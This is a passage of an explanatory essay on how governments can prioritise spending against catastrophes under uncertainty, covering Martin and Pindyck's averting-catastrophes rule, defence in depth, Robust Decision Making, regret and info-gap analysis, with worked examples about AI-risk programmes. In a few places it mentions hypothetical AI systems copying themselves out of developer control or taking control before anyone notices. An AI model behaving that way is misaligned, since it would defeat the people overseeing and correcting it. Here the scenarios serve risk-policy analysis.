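A risk matrix is even simpler than a score. Officials rate a risk's frequency and severity, then look up its priority in a table. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that national and international standards have encouraged the use of these matrices, although little research has rigorously tested whether they improve decisions. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, suggests replacing such rankings with simple, fully quantitative models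 and having managers review the results. That may suit a small ministry better than full portfolio optimisation, which would require it to estimate how the failures of all its measures are related.

### Two catastrophes that are each worth averting

Measures against unrelated catastrophes can overlap when the measures are very large. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society can face several catastrophes, each worth averting on its own, and still be right to let some of them happen.

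They begin with two disasters that will certainly occur at some future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption today and at the future date. Welfare at each date is −1 divided by consumption, so losing a dollar reduces welfare more when people are poorer.

| Society averts | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
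|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −1 − 4 = −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −1.54 − 3.08 = −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −2.37 − 2.37 = −4.73 |

Willingness to pay is the largest share of consumption that society would give up to avert a disaster. Here it is 40 per cent for either disaster, because paying that much would bring welfare back to −5. Each project costs only 35 per cent, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve both, but society does best by averting only one disaster.

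Society would pay at most 60 per cent to avert both disasters, not 80. After giving up 40 per cent for one project, it would give up only another 20 percentage points for the other. That is a third of the 60 per cent it has left, and the project costs more than that, at 35 per cent.

However, the risk of one disaster also raises the value of averting the other. Society would pay 40 per cent to avert one disaster when it faces both, but only 33 per cent if the other did not exist. This is because the other disaster would leave people poorer, and a further loss harms people more when they are poorer. An analyst who studies one catastrophe in isolation will therefore undervalue averting it, but adding up the separate values overstates the value of averting them all.

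### Benefits add and costs multiply

Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule from a fuller model, in which catastrophes arrive at random and can happen more than once. The derivation needs these symbols:

- *η* is risk aversion, which determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. It is greater than 1, and *n* stands for *η* − 1.
- *δ* is the yearly rate at which society discounts future welfare.
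- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption when there are no catastrophes. Consumption, *C*, starts at 1.
- *λ*ᵢ is the average number of catastrophes of type *i* per year.
- *z*ᵢ is the fraction of consumption that remains after one of them.
- *w*ᵢ is society's willingness to pay to avert all catastrophes of type *i*, as a share of consumption for ever.
- *τ*ᵢ is what averting them would actually cost, as a permanent tax on consumption.

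Welfare in any year is −1/(*nC*ⁿ). Growth lowers the average of 1/*C*ⁿ at a rate of *ng* a year, and catastrophes of type *i* raise it at a rate of

*d*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ × (average of 1/*z*ᵢⁿ − 1).

Adding up discounted welfare over all future years gives a total of −1/(*nD*), where

*D* = *δ* + *ng* − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … ).

A larger *D* brings welfare closer to zero, which is an improvement. The rule then follows in four steps.

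1. Averting catastrophe *i* removes *d*ᵢ from the bracket, so *D* rises to *D* + *d*ᵢ.
2. A tax of *w*ᵢ multiplies the welfare loss by 1/(1 − *w*ᵢ)ⁿ. Willingness to pay is the tax that exactly cancels the gain from step 1, so 1/(1 − *w*ᵢ)ⁿ = 1 + *d*ᵢ/*D*. Call the last term the benefit, *B*ᵢ. If society averts several catastrophes, their *d*ᵢ add up, so their benefits add up too.
3. The actual taxes leave people with (1 − *τ*₁)(1 − *τ*₂)… of their consumption. If *K*ᵢ = 1/(1 − *τ*ᵢ)ⁿ − 1, the taxes together multiply the welfare loss by (1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)…, so the costs multiply.
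4. Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

*V* = (1 + sum of the *B*ᵢ) ÷ (product of the (1 + *K*ᵢ)).

Doing nothing gives a *V* of 1. When *η* is 2, a *V* of 1.4 is as good for society as a permanent 40 per cent rise in consumption. (The benefits don't add exactly in the example with two dates, where both disasters are certain.)

The rule implies a hurdle for each further project. If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁. In one of their examples, *η* is 3, and society would pay 60 per cent of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20 per cent to avert the second. Averting the second would cost only 10 per cent, half of what it seems to be worth. But *B*₂/*K*₂ is 2.4, below the hurdle of 6.25, so society should not avert the second catastrophe.

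### Why choosing one at a time fails

Averting the worst catastrophe first and then reconsidering can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck show this with an example of three catastrophes and an *η* of 2. Society would pay up to half its consumption to avert catastrophe 1, and averting it would cost a third. Society would pay up to 37.5 per cent to avert either of the others, at a cost of 20 per cent each. Catastrophe 1 therefore has a *B* of 1 and a *K* of 0.5, and the others each have a *B* of 0.6 and a *K* of 0.25.

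| Society averts | *V* |
|---|---|
| 1 only | 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 = 1.39 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 = 1.37 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.2 ÷ 1.56 = 1.41 |

Society does best by averting catastrophes 2 and 3 but not 1, even though it should choose 1 if it could avert only one of the three, and averting all three would be better than averting 1 alone. A government that chose one at a time would start with catastrophe 1, add 2, and then stop because adding 3 would make things worse. It would never reach the best set, because that would require dropping its first choice.

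This resembles the case of X, Y and Z, where the best single purchase was not part of the best set, but the mistake is smaller here. The difference between 1.39 and 1.41 is worth about 1.5 per cent of consumption, which is a large sum for a whole society but small compared with the gain from doing either.

Many small catastrophes can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose society would pay 2 per cent of consumption to avert any one of many small catastrophes, and averting each costs 1.5 per cent. Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should avert 17 of them if *η* is 2, nine if *η* is 3, and six if *η* is 4. Spending to avert small catastrophes can also mean that a large one is no longer worth averting.

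The ordinary cost-benefit test can still rule out projects. If a project costs more than society would pay for it on its own, it doesn't belong in any set of interventions.

### An illustration with seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven catastrophes to show how it might work in practice. They express costs and willingness to pay as percentages of consumption.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay, *η* = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, *η* = 4 | Avert? |
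|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 2 | 15.9 | Yes | 30.9 | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8 | No | 18.0 | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6 | Yes | 14.1 | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7 | Yes | 7.9 | No |
| Floods | 2 | 6.1 | Yes | 9.6 | Yes |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1 | Yes | 8.2 | No |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1 | No | 2.0 | No |

Averting each of the seven catastrophes passes the ordinary cost-benefit test at both levels of risk aversion, but society should avert only five of them when *η* is 2 and four when *η* is 4. At the higher level, climate catastrophe replaces bioterrorism in the set. The model assumes that a climate catastrophe comes once in 250 years on average and destroys a fifth of consumption, while a bioterrorist attack comes once in 25 years and destroys 3 per cent. A more risk-averse society will pay more to avoid the rare but severe event.

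In this illustration, a simple ranking works better than the theory might suggest. Sorting the catastrophes by willingness to pay per unit of cost puts the right five at the top when *η* is 2 and the right four when *η* is 4. But the ranking doesn't show how many to avert. Based on the table, a government that averted all seven would lose the equivalent of about 0.9 per cent of consumption compared with the best set when *η* is 2, and 1.9 per cent when *η* is 4.

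Errors in the inputs could easily matter more than that. For nuclear terrorism, Martin and Pindyck average two estimates of the yearly rate, 7 per cent and 0.5 per cent, and round the result to 4 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, their formula gives a willingness to pay of between 1 and 1.6 per cent of consumption, below the assumed cost of 3 per cent, so nuclear terrorism would drop out of both sets. They know of no estimates of what it would cost to avert pandemics and use 2 per cent as a best guess. They describe the numbers as speculative and largely illustrative. Their list also leaves out nuclear war, asteroid impacts and AI.

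### When the rule matters

The hurdle for a new project rises with the total benefit of the other projects in the set. For a ministry whose whole budget reduces risk by a fraction of a percentage point over a decade, that total is tiny and the hurdle stays close to 1. The ministry's difficulties come from proposals it can't split and safeguards that overlap. Martin and Pindyck's rule is for deciding how much a whole society should spend on averting all catastrophes, when that may be a tenth of total consumption.

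The rule also depends on *η* being greater than 1. If *η* equals 1, which economists call log utility, losing a given percentage of consumption reduces wellbeing by the same amount at any level of wealth. Willingness to pay then doesn't depend on what else might go wrong, and society should avert every catastrophe for which it would pay more than the cost. Martin and Pindyck report that research in finance and macroeconomics usually puts *η* between 2 and 5, but they regard its value as partly a choice for policymakers. The ordinary test would also work if both costs and benefits changed the growth rate of consumption rather than its level, an assumption they find less reasonable.

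Most real policies make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. In the model, reducing a catastrophe's frequency by some share gives the same share of the benefit *B*. If *η* is 2 and society would pay 50 per cent of its consumption to remove a danger, *B* is 1. Halving the danger has a benefit of 0.5, for which society would pay 33 per cent. Society would therefore pay two thirds as much for half the reduction, which favours partial measures against several dangers if those measures are cheap. But under one natural assumption about costs, Martin and Pindyck find that society should avert each catastrophe either fully or not at all, with at most one exception.

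The model can't account for human extinction, which is some people's main concern. It treats deaths as an equivalent loss of consumption, and if consumption could fall to zero, the expected loss would be infinite, as Weitzman described. Martin and Pindyck rule this out by assuming that the worst outcomes are sufficiently rare.

### Prevention, response and resilience

A simpler model may be more useful for extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence, all of which must fail for humanity to go extinct. Prevention reduces the chance that a catastrophe starts, response reduces the chance that it grows to a global scale, and resilience reduces the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery.

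If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of starting, a 20 per cent chance of then becoming global, and a 1 per cent chance of then causing extinction, the overall risk is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.02 per cent.

Halving any one of these chances halves the overall risk. As the EA Forum's entry on defence in depth points out, the benefit depends on the proportional change in a layer, whatever the starting probability. Lowering the last chance from 1 to 0.5 per cent reduces the overall risk as much as lowering the first from 10 to 5 per cent.

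Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significantly on all three layers. Diminishing returns are a good reason to do so. Suppose the first $10 million spent on any layer cuts its chance of failure by 30 per cent, and each later $10 million cuts what remains by 10 per cent. Spending $30 million on one layer leaves 57 per cent of the risk (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9), while spending $10 million on each leaves 34 per cent (0.7³). The advice fails if one layer is very hard to improve. If the first $10 million for resilience cut its chance of failure by only 2 per cent, the ministry would do better to spend all its money on the other two.

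An official who wants to reduce expected deaths rather than the risk of extinction should put more weight on prevention, because most of the expected deaths come from catastrophes that some people survive.

Layers can also fail together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of bad global governance, which would not cause extinction itself but would weaken the defences. Governments that distrust each other may be worse at both preventing and containing a pandemic, and a shared cause like this makes the multiplication underestimate the risk. Better co-operation would strengthen several layers at once, but officials would miss this benefit if they assessed co-operation as a measure for only one layer.

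### The balance in AI safety

Two of the ministry's three pandemic proposals, sequencing waste water and stockpiling respirators, would help after an outbreak has begun, but both of its AI proposals are meant to prevent a catastrophe. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds the same focus on prevention in the policies leading AI developers have published. These policies concentrate on testing models, deciding whether to release them and restricting their use, and say little about how developers, governments and the operators of essential services would act together if those measures failed. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control but doesn't go on to improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it is.

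Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that slows down or pays for emergency capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies may also prefer not to commit to particular actions, because vagueness helps them negotiate with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of essential services and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans and run exercises. The smallest useful version would need only some scenarios, a few willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, so it could cost far less than the ministry's testing unit. But organisations might file plans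 that they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and everyone might then feel safer than they are. Mengesha acknowledges this danger and does not estimate how much the registry would reduce risk.

He accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations for existential risk, but argues that because some failures are inevitable, the next unit of effort may achieve more elsewhere. The three-layer model shows how both can be true. Suppose prevention fails 2 per cent of the time and response, which has received little funding, fails 90 per cent of the time. Almost all the protection comes from prevention. Yet if the next $10 million could lower the failure rate of prevention to 1.8 per cent or that of response to 60 per cent, spending it on prevention would cut the overall risk by a tenth, while spending it on response would cut it by a third.

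Those figures are invented, and the advantage of response depends on having time to respond. If an AI system could take control before anyone noticed, no emergency plan would help. If half of the remaining risk came from failures that fast, the same spending on response would cut the total by about a sixth, still more than a tenth. If nine tenths did, it would cut the total by only about 3 per cent, and the ministry should spend the money on prevention.

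## Testing a choice against many possible futures

Whether the ministry should next fund prevention or response depends on how fast an AI failure would unfold, which nobody knows in advance. When advisers can't settle such a question, analysts can work out how each option would do under each possible answer, then look for one that does tolerably well under all of them.

Suppose the ministry is comparing three large programmes for reducing AI risk. Programme A concentrates on misuse, B on keeping AI systems under human control, and C splits the money between the two. The advisers describe three possible futures. In the first, most of the danger comes from misuse. In the second, most of it comes from loss of control. In the third, AI progresses slowly and there is little risk to remove. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each programme would avert in each future.

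| | Misuse | Loss of control | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An adviser who assigns probabilities to the futures can calculate expected values. Three advisers with different probabilities would each recommend a different programme:

| Probability of misuse, loss of control, slow progress | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | A |
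| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | B |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | C |

Every programme averts one point if progress is slow, so that scenario doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking depends on how the remaining probability is split between the two dangers. A is best if misuse accounts for more than two thirds of it, B is best if misuse accounts for less than half, and C is best in between.

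Analysts can also compare the programmes without probabilities by using regret, which is the gap in a given future between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. If the danger turns out to be loss of control, B averts five points and A only one, so a ministry that chose A has a regret of four points.

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
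| A | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

C has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best programme in either of the dangerous futures. In any of the futures, a minister who chose C would end up at most two points below the best programme.

### Robust Decision Making

Officials can test three programmes against three futures by hand. In Robust Decision Making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, a computer does this for hundreds or thousands of futures. The analysts do what they call exploratory modelling, running a model under many combinations of assumptions without treating any single run as a forecast.

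*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as running the usual analysis backwards, starting from a plan and looking for the futures in which it would fail. One of its examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to meet growing demand by using 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, but did not consider climate change. RAND helped it revisit the plan two years later.

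1. **Frame the decision.** The agency's managers and constituents discussed their goals, the actions open to them and what they were unsure about, including the future climate, the price of imported water and whether the recycling targets were realistic.
2. **Run the plan through many futures.** RAND built a computer model and ran the plan up to 2030 under 200 sets of assumptions.
3. **Measure performance.** The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.
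4. **Find the conditions for failure.** A statistical search looked for a simple description that fitted the failures but not the successes. Of six uncertain quantities, three explained the high costs, and only when they occurred together: rainfall at least 10 per cent lower, at least 3 per cent less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than planners expected.
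5. **Revise the plan and show the trade-offs.** RAND compared the original with six alternatives. Adding every improvement on the list removed nearly all the failures but was the hardest plan to carry out. The agency chose a middle course, with more recycling, more storage of water for dry years and a review every five years, which failed in 25 cases.

The fourth step is the main difference between this method and an ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary one input at a time. Varying only the rainfall would not have revealed a weakness that appears when three things go wrong at once.

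The ministry could examine its AI testing unit in the same way. Its causal model assumed a 1.5 per cent chance that someone builds a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the unit would test every such model. Suppose the true chance could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 per cent, and that developers might hand over only a quarter of the dangerous models. These are the percentage points averted in nine futures:

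| Chance that someone builds a catastrophic model | Unit tests 25% of them | Unit tests 50% | Unit tests all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 3% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

If the minister wants at least 0.05 points for the money, the unit fails in four of the nine futures. If it had a legal right of access to every model, it would fail only in the futures where the chance is 0.5 per cent. Those futures have the least risk to remove, so the minister may decide to accept failure in them. The officials would then weigh the other failures, which the law would prevent, against the difficulty of passing it.

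### What the method needs

Analysts need a simulation model that connects actions to results. The water agency had software for tracking supply and demand, and a long record of rainfall. The ministry has only its small causal trees, and running them ten thousand times won't reveal a route to catastrophe that isn't already in them.

Analysts also need a plausible range for each input. If the range is too narrow, they will miss real failures, and if it is too wide, every option will fail somewhere. In 2000 David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology, using theory and data to limit the inputs to their model. For instance, they limited one measure of how energy costs affect economic growth to between 0 and 0.1. A search algorithm then picked 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the rest. They recommended combining taxes and subsidies under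 a wide range of conditions, then searched the remaining combinations for counterexamples. Nobody has comparable data for limiting the probability that an AI system escapes control.

The performance measure can determine which plan looks robust. Under the water agency's rule, a plan that overspends by 20 per cent fails, while one that overspends by 19 per cent still counts as a success. A different limit would change the number of failures and perhaps the choice of plan.

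Analysts must also judge which futures matter. If the plan fails in 120 of 200 cases, it fails under 60 per cent of the combinations that the analysts chose to run, which does not mean that it has a 60 per cent chance of failure. Had they included more dry futures, the plan would have failed more often, although the climate would be no different.

Lempert and colleagues give an example in which the choice of futures reversed the conclusion. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to the whole loss, along with 16 other quantities, and found that the guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any level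 of payment above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee, and by RAND's own assessment its analysis contributed significantly to the debate. The example shows how a convenient assumption can determine the answer when analysts consider only one future.

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

RAND's researchers often leave the final choice to the decision maker. Decision theorists offer rules for making it, but these rules lead to different choices even for the ministry's small table.

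| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Maximin: choose the option with the best worst result | All three tie |
| Minimax regret: choose the smallest maximum regret | C |
| Satisficing: avert at least 3 points in as many futures as possible | C |
| Satisficing: avert at least 4 points in as many futures as possible | A or B |
| Equal probabilities: choose the best average result | B or C |

Maximin cannot separate the programmes here because they all have the same worst case, the future in which AI progresses slowly. The rule can lead officials to base a decision on a future in which their choice hardly matters. Farber's α-maxmin would favour B because it also gives some weight to the best case, where B scores five points.

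Regret avoids this problem, since a future in which all options do equally well adds no regret to any of them. But it can make an option look bad only because another would have done very well. Satisficing means looking for a result that is good enough. It suits an official who has a real requirement to meet, such as a legal limit on risk, but an arbitrary threshold makes the choice arbitrary too.

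Ranking programmes by their *average* regret gives the same order as treating the three futures as equally likely and ranking programmes by their expected results. The best possible results in the three futures average 3.33 points. Each programme's average regret is 3.33 minus its own average result, so the programme with the lowest average regret always has the highest average result.

### Adding or removing a future

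Adding or removing a single future, however unlikely, can change a ranking by maximum regret. If the advisers decide that loss of control is too speculative and remove it, the largest regrets become 0 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so A now ranks first.

Adding a future can also change the result. Suppose an adviser proposes a fourth future, in which a hostile state tries to steal the most capable AI models. A and B each fund enough security to stop the theft, which averts four points. C spreads its money too thinly to stop the theft and averts none.

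| | Largest regret in three futures | Regret in the new future | Largest regret in four futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The ministry would now choose B over C, even if everyone thought the theft had one chance in a million. An adviser who wants a particular programme can exploit this by proposing a future in which the other programmes do badly. If the ministry compared expected values instead, a future that unlikely would make almost no difference.

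Officials therefore need a rule for admitting futures before they see the results. They could, for example, require a causal story that several advisers find credible. But deciding that a future is plausible enough to include is already a rough judgement of probability.

### Info-gap analysis

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory starts from a best estimate instead of a list of futures. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. In info-gap analysis, this means measuring how wrong the estimate could be before each option stops being good enough.

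Suppose the adviser who gives misuse a probability of 0.6, loss of control 0.2 and slow progress 0.2 is certain of the last figure but unsure how the remaining 0.8 divides between the two dangers. The minister wants to avert at least two points in expectation. Programme A does so as long as the probability of misuse is at least 0.33, so the adviser's estimate can be about 0.27 too high. Programme B misses the target even if the estimate is right, because it averts only 1.8 points. Programme C averts 2.6 points however the 0.8 is divided, so it meets the target whatever the error in the split.

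If the minister demands 2.7 points instead, C falls short at every probability of misuse. A meets the demand only while that probability stays above 0.57, which leaves room for an error of about 0.03 in the estimate. The more the minister demands, the more the choice depends on the estimate being right. An analyst can draw this as a curve for each option, so that officials can see how much room for error they would give up for a better result.

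Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of the method, objects that it tests a choice only against futures close to the estimate. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he calls such a test "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor and the truth could be far from it.

Suppose the best estimate is that dangerous AI will arrive in ten years, but it could arrive at any time in the next fifty. Plan X works if it arrives between year 7 and year 13. Plan Y works at any time except between year 11 and year 12, when one law has expired and its replacement is not yet in force. X still works if the estimate is wrong by up to three years, while Y can fail if it is wrong by more than one. Info-gap analysis therefore ranks X first, even though X works in only six of the fifty years and Y works in 49.

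Ben-Haim's supporters can answer that the best estimate is the natural place to start, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be before an option fails. That is true if the estimate deserves some trust, but they recommend the method for severe uncertainty, where it often doesn't. Sniedovich also argues, in the earlier *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010), that info-gap's test is a simple case of maximin, since an option passes only if its worst result within a given distance of the estimate is acceptable. Ben-Haim rejects this description because his method does not search for the worst case over all possibilities. For a ministry, that limited search is a more serious concern than whether the method counts as maximin. Robust Decision Making avoids the problem by sampling the whole range of possibilities, although analysts then have to specify how far the range extends.

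### Is robust satisficing a good rule?

Researchers who use Robust Decision Making tend to favour robust satisficing, or choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether this is rational. They consider the method too young to have a track record in long-term policy, so they look for reasons in principle.

They start from the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy, which is to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value, even if the evidence doesn't fix those probabilities. But an option can be best on that guess and terrible on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. If the ministry guesses 0.6 for misuse and 0.2 for loss of control, it will choose A. If the right figures were 0.3 and 0.5, A would avert an expected 1.9 points and B would avert 3.0.

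Some philosophers represent such uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, which they compare to a committee whose members each hold one distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad find that the usual rules for such committees give too much power to a few members. One rule permits any option that is best on at least one distribution. If the ministry's three advisers were the committee, this rule would permit all three programmes. Another rule ranks options by their lowest expected value, so only the most pessimistic member counts. Robust satisficing seems better because it takes account of how many members find an option acceptable.

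However, there are infinitely many distributions between the advisers' figures, so analysts can't count them. They need a way to measure the relative size of different parts of the set, and such a measure looks very much like a probability of probabilities. If it is one, they can use it to average the distributions into a single one, and the deep uncertainty disappears. For example, a minister who gives the first two advisers an equal chance of being right should put misuse at 0.45 and loss of control at 0.35. The expected values are then 2.35 for A, 2.4 for B and 2.6 for C, so the minister would choose C by ordinary expected value, without any rule about robustness.

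Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply. On one view of evidence, even a perfect reasoner would have imprecise beliefs, so no member of the committee holds the one correct distribution. A measure of how many members approve is therefore not a probability that someone is right. But researchers in the field often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist and so fits badly with this reply. The reply is weaker still when analysts count futures, as RAND did for the water agency. Exactly one future will happen, so giving each the same weight is hard to distinguish from giving each the same probability. In the journal version, *Tough enough?* (2022), Mogensen and Thorstad say only that the objection may be answerable.

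Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should settle for good enough. In the 1960s, the management scientist Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is *best* on the largest share of distributions. They compare this to an election in which each voter names one favourite. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer taxes alone. If someone splits the mixture into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each may get 30 per cent, and taxes alone will win. Starr's rule is vulnerable to this problem because analysts can divide any policy into versions. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so the two versions don't take votes from each other.

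The advantage disappears if analysts define "acceptable" by regret, as they commonly do in Robust Decision Making, because regret depends on which other options are available. Minimax regret has a similar problem, as the ministry's table shows. If someone proposes programme D, which averts eight points in the misuse future, none under loss of control and one under slow progress, the largest regrets become 4 for A, 7 for B, 5 for C and 5 for D. The ministry would then switch from C to A because D was added, even though it doesn't choose D.

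Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, such as a maximum tolerable risk, particularly for global catastrophes. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even after learning that nothing could have prevented it, although regret in the technical sense would be zero. RAND's researchers have defended using regret by arguing that officials don't want to look foolish afterwards, which may explain what officials want but is a poor reason to accept a higher risk.

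Under a fixed threshold, as under a ceiling on risk, doing better than required earns no credit, so the ministry may treat a programme that averts three points in every future as no worse than one that averts four at the same cost. Mogensen and Thorstad propose using robust satisficing to narrow the list, then applying other tests to the options that remain. They also concede that another voting method might be better than approval voting, so their comparison supports satisficing over Starr's rule but doesn't show that satisficing is the best rule available.

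### Assigning probabilities anyway

Phillips-Robins would call choosing C a bet too. If the minister cares only about the expected reduction in risk, C is the right choice only when misuse accounts for between half and two thirds of the combined probability of the two dangers.

Defenders of Robust Decision Making can accept most of this. Lempert and colleagues want officials to ask what they would have to believe to choose one option over another, and the answer is often a probability like the two thirds in this example. An adviser who puts the share of misuse at 70 per cent and one who puts it at 90 per cent would both choose A, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

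The dispute remains when the advisers' estimates fall on different sides of the line. Suppose their estimates for misuse run from 0.3 to 0.6, with slow progress fixed at 0.2. In expectation, C then falls at most 0.4 points short of the best programme, while A could fall short by 1.1 points and B by 1.0. A minister with no idea whom to trust has good reason to choose C. But a minister who thinks the adviser with the 0.6 estimate is much more likely to be right should choose A, because looking only at the range would ignore that knowledge. Probabilities are worth using when someone has information about them, even if they are too rough to support a precise ranking.

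### Emissions policy in 100 models

Climate policy provides a completed application on a much larger scale. Economists use integrated assessment models, which link the economy to the climate, to calculate how fast the world should cut emissions. The models disagree, and nobody can say which is right. In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, looked for a policy with low regret across 100 of them. They built the models by combining published components:

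| Component | Versions | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 5 | Population, economic growth and emissions without new policy |
| Climate | 2 | How emissions change the temperature |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 2 | Whether the world can remove more carbon dioxide than it emits after 2050 or only after 2100 |
| Damage | 5 | How warming affects the economy |

The combinations give 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 models. For each one, the researchers calculated the path of emissions cuts up to 2300 that would produce the highest expected welfare if that model were right. They tested each of these 100 policies in all 100 models, which gave 10,000 results. A policy's regret in a model was the welfare it lost compared with the policy designed for that model. Where earlier work gave probabilities for a quantity inside a model, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions, the researchers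 averaged over its possible values, but they assigned no probabilities to the models themselves.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero in 2050, and soon afterwards the world removes more than it emits. Only about a fifth of the 100 policies reach zero by then. The fastest reaches it in 2040, and about 30 per cent take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels, and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C depending on the model. Across all 10,000 results, the average is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C. The chosen policy lowers the average by only 0.4°C, so its main benefit is avoiding the hottest outcomes.

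Fast cuts have low regret because emitting too much is usually a worse mistake than emitting too little. A policy that allowed about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best amount had about four times the average regret of one that allowed 500 billion tonnes less, and about fifteen times the maximum regret.

The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. If growth falls from 2 per cent a year to 1.9, the economy is about 9 per cent smaller after a century, while a single year's loss does not compound. One of the five damage components has this feature, so it appears in 20 of the 100 models. Because minimax regret depends on the worst cases, those 20 models strongly influence the result. A reader who finds lasting damage to growth implausible would want to see the ranking without them.

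Rennels and colleagues also had to limit this damage component. In its original form, cold countries such as Mongolia and Finland could eventually become thousands of times richer because of warming, so the researchers capped the gain at 500 per cent of a country's normal output. The cap seems sensible, but it is another judgement about which futures to include.

The models cover climate damage more thoroughly than the cost of cutting emissions. Both versions of the cost component come from the same older model, and Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they had few to choose from. If cutting emissions quickly turned out to be far more expensive than in either version, a government could regret acting too fast. The study includes few such futures, so it may overstate how much more a government would regret acting too slowly than too fast.

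Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest average welfare when all 100 models are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years after the minimax-regret policy, which they take as evidence that averaging models leads to slower cuts than avoiding regret. But among the 100 policies, the one with the lowest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050. Minimising average regret, as they define it, is the same goal as maximising average welfare, just as it was in the ministry's table. A difference in goals therefore can't explain why the average-welfare policy reaches zero so much later than the one with the lowest average regret. Part of the reason may be that the latter had to come from the original 100, while the researchers optimised the average-welfare policy separately.

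Comparing the two regret rules is a better test of the effect of worst-case thinking, because both are applied to the same 100 policies. The policies they select are nearly identical until 2050. After that, under the policy with the lowest average regret, the world takes several decades longer to start removing more carbon dioxide than it emits. The case for fast cuts in the next 25 years therefore doesn't depend on worst-case thinking, which makes that part of the recommendation more convincing.

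The main findings also held when the researchers used a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, although this generally led to slower cuts. The researchers did not allow any policy to change as governments learn. If it became clear by 2040 whether warming slows growth, a government could speed up or relax its cuts, so it would have less reason to commit today to a single path for the next three centuries.

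## Deciding what to do first and when to change course

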